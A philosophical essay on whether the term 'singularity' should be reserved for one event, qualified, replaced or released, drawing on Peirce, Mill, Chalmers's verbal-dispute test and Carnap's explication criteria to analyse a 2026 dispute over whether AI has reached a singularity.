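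These labels are weak evidence of how the public understands "superintelligence", and weaker evidence for "singularity", which names an event rather than a kind of mind. They are more relevant to whether "singularity" should be replaced. Bostrom chose "superintelligence" partly because "singularity" had gathered too many meanings. Twelve years later, a government was using his replacement as a name for AI policy in general, and the people who wrote that policy did not have to follow his definition.

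## Should the word be reserved for one event?

The meaning of "superintelligence" has begun to loosen, as that of "singularity" did, so switching to a new word may only postpone the problem. People who would reserve "singularity" for one event can say that someone will eventually have to protect the meaning of some word, and that it may as well be the famous one. But they still have to show that any word needs this protection, and they offer several arguments.

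### A claim that somebody can check

One argument is about testing what people announce:

1. Anyone who announces that the singularity has arrived is making a claim, and a claim is worth little if nobody could find out that it was false.
2. Nobody can check whether an event has happened without knowing which event it is.
3. While the word covers several events, listeners don't know which one the speaker means.
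4. So people should reserve the word for one event that somebody can check.

The premises look right to me, but they only show that listeners need to know what the event is. A speaker can tell them in one more sentence, as Jack Clark did for the International Monetary Fund, or can skip the special word and say "AI systems now design their successors without human help."

Reserving the word doesn't guarantee that people can check whether the event has happened, either. Magnus would reserve it for the point past which people cannot predict anything, and compares forecasting to driving at night. The headlights normally light the road for about a hundred metres, and the singularity is the moment when the driver can see nothing past the windscreen. A driver would notice that at once, but a forecaster wouldn't, because a forecast for 2030 can't fail before 2030. A note under the post acknowledges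 that people can identify such a horizon only after passing it. So in July 2026, Magnus's sense of the word would have been about as hard to test as whatever Altman meant.

The best reply is that speakers rarely add the extra sentence defining the word. A fixed meaning would make that sentence unnecessary, as it does for "solar eclipse", where nobody has to ask for a definition. I think this is the strongest argument for reserving a word, but a default meaning works only once most speakers share it. The argument explains why a shared meaning would be useful, but not how to establish one.

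### Crying wolf

A second argument is that using the word for ordinary progress makes it less useful for announcing the real event. If something like Good's explosion began, people would want to tell one another quickly, and they would use the word "singularity". Listeners would take less notice if they had already heard the announcement in years when nothing of the kind happened.

To illustrate the last premise with invented numbers, suppose the event has a 1% chance of starting in any given year, and people always announce it when it does. If they are strict and wrongly announce it in only 1% of ordinary years, an announcement means there is about a 50% chance that the event has begun. If they are loose and announce it in half of all ordinary years, that chance is about 2%.

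A little testimony suggests that this started long before 2026. In *Singularity Defined and Refined* (2013), the pseudonymous writer Singularity Utopia reported often meeting people who thought the Singularity had already happened. The writer blamed Singularity University for suggesting that it was merely "dramatic technological change", a definition that the iPhone or Google Glass might meet.

People probably wouldn't depend on the word "singularity" to recognize the event, since they could look at what the machines were doing. Speakers also change names quickly when they need to. People called the war of 1914–18 "the Great War" until a second one made the name awkward, and the lack of a word didn't stop anyone from noticing the second war.

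A war is hard to miss, whereas an intelligence explosion could plausibly take months and happen mostly inside a few companies, leaving outsiders dependent on what insiders told them. But the 50% figure assumed strict announcers, and the loudest announcers of 2026 ran companies with AI products to sell. Outsiders would do better to ask such people for evidence than to ask them to use the word consistently.

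### Peirce's rules

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought misusing technical words was morally wrong. In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) argued that no study becomes scientific until it has a technical vocabulary in which each term has a single meaning accepted by all its students. He thought chemistry and the other classifying sciences had shown that people give up their private habits only when good manners require it. So, he argued, whoever introduces a new conception must invent an acceptable term for it, and everyone else must then adopt that term, resent any attempt to change its original meaning, and refuse other technical terms for the same thing. In his 1903 rules, quoted in Haack's *The Meaning of Pragmatism* (2009), he called it "a shameful offense" to use a word in a sense its creator didn't give it.

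By this argument, Vinge introduced a concept, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and named it "singularity", so everyone else should use the word in his sense.

Mathematicians used "singularity" first, but Peirce's rules would not necessarily reserve it for them. He allowed a term several meanings if they apply to "objects of different categories that can never be mistaken for one another", and few people would confuse a singularity in a black hole with one in computing. He also accepted ignoring uses before a chosen date. Biologists ignore names older than Linnaeus, who founded their system of classification in the eighteenth century, and Peirce suggested that philosophers go back no further than the medieval scholastics.

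Ulam's use of the word is harder to set aside. His 1958 sentence is about technology and human affairs, as Vinge's 1993 paper is, so people can easily mistake one conception for the other. Someone who says "we are in the singularity" and means that life is changing beyond recognition is closer to Ulam than to Vinge, and Peirce's rule gives Ulam priority because he used the word first. Specialists could restore Vinge's claim by counting priority only from 1993, as biologists count it from Linnaeus, but somebody would have to choose the year, and Peirce imagined a congress of philosophers for such decisions.

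Good's earlier term is also a problem. If "singularity" means the loop in which machines design better machines, Good introduced that conception in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Peirce opposed adding a second technical term for a conception that already had a suitable one. Under his rule, Chalmers should not have used "a singularity" as a synonym for "an intelligence explosion", and Altman's podcast was not the first violation.

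Peirce would probably have disliked the word. He wanted technical terms without "sweetness or charms" that might tempt loose writers, and in 1903 he advised philosophers to choose words so outlandish that loose thinkers would leave them alone. Magnus thinks that taking "singularity" from physics might be the field's best naming decision ever, because the metaphor conveys the whole argument. By Peirce's standard that is a defect, because such an appealing word tempts other people to use it and is hard to reserve for specialists.

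### How Peirce let "pragmatism" go

Peirce had himself lost the word "pragmatism". He used it in the early 1870s at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the doctrine that the whole meaning of a concept lies in its conceivable bearing on conduct. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say what would happen if somebody tried to scratch it. He left the word out of the 1878 paper in which he published the idea, because in everyday English it then meant officious meddling, and a pragmatist, according to Haack, was a busybody.

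Peirce's friend William James put the philosophical sense of "pragmatism" into print in 1898. James credited Peirce but said that he would interpret the principle more broadly. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller then adopted the word for his own doctrine, which he later called humanism. Peirce was content until literary journals took the word up and British critics criticized it as a bad name for a meaning that he had designed it to exclude.

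In 1905 Peirce gave up the word "pragmatism", writing that it was time to "kiss his child good-by". For his original definition he announced a new word, "pragmaticism", which was "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers". The ending followed a scheme he proposed in the same article, in which "-ism" would mark a doctrine in general and "-icism" a stricter version of it.

Peirce was right that others would leave "pragmaticism" alone, but the older word, "pragmatism", kept spreading. James had not chosen that name, and he wrote in the preface to *Pragmatism* that he did not like it, "but apparently it is too late to change it". A century later, Haack judged that the word had gained so many incompatible connotations that its meaning was almost impossible to recover. In ordinary English it now tends to mean putting expediency before principle.

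Peirce, who wrote the strictest rules about words and had the best claim to "pragmatism", gave up the word and coined "pragmaticism" to replace it. He professed only satisfaction with how usage had changed, and observed that names such as "utilitarianism" and "positivism" had "irrevocably and very conveniently" broadened too. Some of that satisfaction may have been feigned, since Haack hears disappointment in his earlier rule about shameful offences.

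Peirce's case differs from Vinge's in two ways. First, Peirce had a rival doctrine to distance himself from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the new name with his arguments with James, who took a more pluralist view of truth. Second, Peirce gave the old name away himself, but Vinge died in 2024, so nobody now has Peirce's standing to give "singularity" away or to refuse.

Peirce was less strict about reserving words than people who quote him may suppose. Under one rule in a manuscript of about 1902, transcribed on the site FromThePage, using a philosophical term in a conflicting sense is wrongdoing. The next rule lets philosophers generalise a term if that helps philosophy advance, provided they supply a "limiting word" to mark the old conception. A later rule permits a new term where the existing one is a positive hindrance. Peirce therefore endorsed reserving, qualifying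 and replacing terms, and in 1905 he gave up one of his own. To apply his rules to "singularity", we would first have to decide whether the word still helps anyone's research, which the AI risk researchers who dropped it disputed.

### Can anyone enforce a definition?

People who would release the word usually begin with how language works:

1. A word means what its users use it to mean.
2. Nobody can make them stop.
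3. So it is pointless to ask people to reserve one.

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* describes how something that at first only happens to accompany a word's meaning can in time replace it. His example is "pagan", which came from the Latin for a villager. People in the countryside were slower than townspeople to become Christians, so the word came to suggest the old religion and then stopped meaning a villager. "Singularity" may be changing in the same way. In Vinge's account, speed accompanied greater-than-human intelligence, and in Clark's only the speed remains.

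Singularity Utopia made a similar point with "awful", which once meant full of awe, and objected to Michael Anissimov's advice to stick to the "original documents" as if they were scripture. Singularity Utopia argued that no individual or organisation should impose an absolute definition. But in the same post, Singularity Utopia called other people's definitions incorrect and insisted that the Singularity is limitless intelligence that creates utopia and has nothing to do with unpredictability.

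The second premise is too strong, because some organizations do fix the meaning of words. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Textbooks and museums changed, and schoolchildren learned eight planets instead of nine.

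The astronomers who redefined "planet" in 2006 didn't restore its original sense. The ancient Greeks used the word for wandering lights, which included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Peirce used "planet" as an example of how meanings can improve, remarking that it meant much more in his day than in the time of the Greek astronomer Hipparchus. Anyone who takes the 2006 decision as a model for "singularity" should want the most useful definition, which may not be Vinge's.

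The astronomers also had a union that already approved the names of objects in space. Its members needed a ruling because in 2005 other astronomers had announced Eris, an object about the size of Pluto, and consistency required either adding Eris to the planets or removing Pluto. AI researchers have no such union. Singularity University has come closest to owning "singularity". It bought the brand, according to *The Singularity Wars*, and used it for one of the loosest senses. Even with their advantages, the astronomers couldn't stop people from calling Pluto a planet in conversation.

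A profession can therefore fix a word's meaning for its own members but not for the public. A campaign to correct podcasts and newspapers would fail, but a journal editor could usefully ask contributors to use "singularity" in only one sense.

### Reach

A vivid word brings people to a subject they might otherwise never think about. Ted Chu, a former chief economist at General Motors, granted this in a 2014 post on the Singularity Weblog, saying he was glad that a catchy word was opening people's eyes to a time when humans would no longer be the most intelligent and powerful creatures in the world. If it is good for people to consider that prospect, and a popular word gets more of them to do so than a technical one, then specialists should be pleased to lose control of the word.

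Chu had mixed feelings, however. He thought the word suggested to most people a frightening future in which technology overwhelms them, and gave them nothing to aim for. "We need a weapon, but a flag is more important", he wrote. His own book on humanity's future mentions the concept only in passing.

A word that spreads without its meaning can also discredit its subject. The 2014 debate between Dvorsky and Naam began with a *Popular Science* article in which Erik Sofge called the Singularity a faith-based initiative infused with science fiction. Naam also called the word's aura quasi-religious. Dvorsky, who expected machine superintelligence, complained that the baggage had made "Singularity-denialism fashionable". So some of the people the word reached learned only that the idea was a religion for geeks, the misreading Yudkowsky had complained about in 2007.

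Chu argued that if the singularity is just accelerating change, which is the loosest sense of the word, it is nothing new, because evolution has been speeding up from the beginning. He thought people would be less afraid if they heard this. They probably would be, but they feared being overtaken by a greater intelligence, and knowing that evolution has always accelerated doesn't make that less likely.

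These writers offer only their impressions of the public. Weighing the argument properly would require data on how many people the word drew to the subject and how many it put off.

### Private definitions

The remaining argument for letting "singularity" become a common word is that specialists lose nothing, because they can define the term in their own papers. Physicists do this with "work". In physics, someone who holds a suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, though in everyday speech that is hard work. The two uses have coexisted for well over a century.

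Readers don't always adopt a new meaning for a familiar term. Haack gives the example of Karl Popper's *Objective Knowledge*. On her reading, what Popper calls objective knowledge is never justified, may not be true, and doesn't require anyone to believe it. She thinks many readers still came away supposing that he had a theory of objective knowledge in the usual sense, which they already had in mind when they opened the book.

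Peirce's exception about different categories helps to separate harmless double meanings from confusing ones. A reader can tell from the context whether "work" belongs to mechanics or to employment. But the strict and loose senses of "singularity" are both about AI, often about the same companies in the same month, so the context doesn't help. An author can and should still define the word, but this makes extra work for specialists. Muehlhauser and Salamon had to begin their 2012 survey with a list of things they were not claiming.

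Adding a qualifier may be easier than reserving the word for one event. "Technological" only separates senses that people seldom confuse. An adjective that named a definition, as "Euclidean" does for geometry, could separate the senses they do confuse. "Vingean singularity" would mean the arrival of minds greater than ours, and a writer could mention a Kurzweilian one in the next sentence without contradiction. Most readers have never heard of Vinge, but Peirce would have called that an advantage. He wrote that if readers don't know what a word means, it is "infinitely better" that they should know that they don't. Writers might still drop the adjective, as they drop "technological".

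### The July quarrel without the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers set out a way to tell how much of a disagreement is about words, using a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Two people can disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel while agreeing on every movement either of them makes.

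Chalmers calls such a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and look for a sentence in the remaining words that the parties still dispute and that is part of the original dispute. A sentence is part of the original dispute if agreeing that it is true, or agreeing that it is false, would lead reasonable parties to agree about the original claim. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it was, except in the rare case where the parties can't state their disagreement without the banned expression.

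Altman said in July 2026 that we are in the singularity, and Stuart Russell said that neither he nor Altman believed it. They might disagree about whether "AI systems can now do AI research without people". If both came to think this true, Russell would presumably concede. If both came to think it false, Altman would not have to retract his claim, because a month earlier he had not expected AI to do even a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research until March 2028. The statement therefore fails the second half of the test, so it is not what they disagree about.

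The table tries other restatements, each standing for a different sense of the word.

| Claim without the word | People who said the singularity is here | Critics | Dispute left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is changing unusually fast | Altman and Musk accept it | Yampolskiy accepts rapid progress | Little |
| A machine far surpasses people in nearly every field | Musk claimed only "many things" | Marcus denies it | None on record |
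| AI improves AI with nobody directing it | Altman, in 2025, saw only a "larval version" | Riemer and Peter deny it | None about July |
| Nobody can foresee the next few years | Altman had made forecasts for the 2030s | Marcus doubts it | None |
| People have lost control of AI | Barrat asserts it | Jackson and Marcus deny it | Yes |

Most of the disagreement disappears. Musk, Altman and their critics broadly agreed that progress was fast, and in their recorded remarks neither Musk nor Altman claimed that a machine was already far beyond people at everything. Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. The dispute in the last row is real.

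Even there, the test has to be repeated, because "control" may be as vague as "singularity". If we ban that word as well, James Barrat and Brian Jackson could probably agree about what happened at Hugging Face. Their remaining disagreement would be about whether people will notice the next such episode in time to stop it. That depends on monitoring and on how fast future systems act, and it matters much more than whether July 2026 deserves a name.

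Banning the word also shows when people only seem to agree. Barrat sided with Altman because he thought AI had slipped out of human control, while Altman, as *Fortune* interprets him, thinks people remain in charge. Chalmers mentions such cases, where people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently.

Another candidate is the forecast that the present kind of progress will lead to superintelligence without a further breakthrough. Altman's 2025 essay, which announced that the takeoff had started, suggests that he believes something like it. Bostrom's remark that current systems lack continual learning is a reason to doubt the forecast, though not a denial of it. Marcus and Miles Brundage had already argued about such questions without the word "singularity" by betting on ten named tasks. So part of the July quarrel was a serious dispute over a forecast, which was easy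 to miss because "we are in the singularity" is in the present tense.

Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, don't capture every merely verbal dispute in philosophy. The test can therefore miss some, and some of the disagreements that survived the ban might also be merely verbal.

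A verbal dispute can still be worth having. Chalmers's examples are laws and contracts, where someone's liberty or money depends on what counts as murder or a fulfilled promise, and words such as "torture" and "terrorism", where the label changes how people treat an act. Nobody seems to have written "singularity" into a law or contract where anything depends on its meaning. The word does have strong associations, but some people associate it with paradise and others with extinction. A government that accepted the label "torture" would know it had accepted a condemnation, but it would not know what it had agreed to if it accepted "we are in the singularity".

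### Carnap's four criteria

Banning a word is a temporary measure, and researchers eventually need some vocabulary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how to replace a vague concept with a better one, a procedure he called explication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, explains, he listed four things to look for in the new concept, all of them matters of degree:

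- similarity: it preserves the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose in hand;
- exactness: it has a clear place in a precise language;
- fruitfulness: it helps people to state laws and to connect their work with established theories;
- simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three require.

Things can share a name without being alike in every way. "Fish" once covered whales, and biologists excluded them because a narrower concept was more useful for research.

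The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears when stated precisely was never a real one. Both could be right about "singularity". Suppose someone asks a researcher whether we are in the singularity and gets an answer about recursive self-improvement. She may have wanted to know whether her job and her children's schooling will make sense in ten years, which is a real question, and the answer has changed the subject. But if she asked that question directly, the researcher would know what to look into.

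The ratings below compare the four options. "Reserve" means keeping the word for Vinge's condition of greater-than-human intelligence, and "replace" means using the narrower terms that AI researchers now use. The ratings are rough, and someone else might rate several options one step higher or lower.

| Option | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Fair: fits Vinge, but not Ulam or Kurzweil | Fair: needs a way to compare minds | Fair: groups machines with enhanced humans | Good: one word, one condition |
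| Qualify with "technological" | Good: keeps nearly every AI use | Poor: leaves the rival senses in place | Poor: supports no test | Good: one more word |
| Replace | Fair: each term keeps one part of the old idea | Good where authors define the term | Good: researchers can ask how the parts are related | Poor: several terms to learn |
| Release | Good for the usage of 2026, poor for Vinge's | Poor | Poor for research | Good: no rules at all |

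Replacing the word with separate terms does best for research, mainly because it is fruitful, as Toby Ord's work with such terms showed. Its poor score for simplicity matters least, since Carnap used simplicity only to choose between concepts that did equally well on the other criteria.

"Release" is a better option than its scores in the table suggest. Carnap thought a concept needed explication only if it wasn't clear enough for its purpose, and most conversations about how strange the year has been don't need a threshold for what counts as a singularity. "Qualify" would also score differently if the adjective named a definition. "Vingean singularity", for example, would be as exact as the reserved word without restricting how other people use "singularity".

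Carnap also had a way of dealing with a word that covers two good concepts. He noticed that scientists use "confirmed" to mean either that evidence has added to a hypothesis's support or that it has made the hypothesis likely to be true. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 1% to 20% confirms it only in the first sense. When people mixed the two senses, they could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap removed the absurdity by defining both senses instead of reserving the word for one.

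Readers can similarly confuse the two senses of "singularity". The Collisons announced it in the sense of very fast change, but a reader who took the word in Vinge's sense might conclude that machines had become more intelligent than people. Separate definitions would prevent this, regardless of who kept the word.

Carnap's list doesn't include how a term sounds or what it brings to mind. Whether we reserve "singularity" for one event or replace it with a new term, the definition could be the same, and so equally exact, but readers would associate only the old word with Kurzweil and the *Terminator* films. Peirce did consider how a term sounds when he deliberately made "pragmaticism" ugly.

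The score for reserving the word could still rise, depending on how AI develops. Peirce thought that a good scientific term picks out a real kind of thing, so its meaning grows as people learn more about that thing. Haack gives the example of "DNA", which biologists introduced in 1944 for a substance with a known chemical make-up. Over the following decades, the term's meaning came to include the double helix and the molecular basis of heredity. If there is a real threshold in the growth of intelligence, at which many things change together, a word reserved for it would gain meaning in the same way, and keeping it free of other uses would have helped later researchers. But if machines overtake people at one task after another over thirty years, with no such threshold, the reserved word would only mark a date that somebody had to pick.
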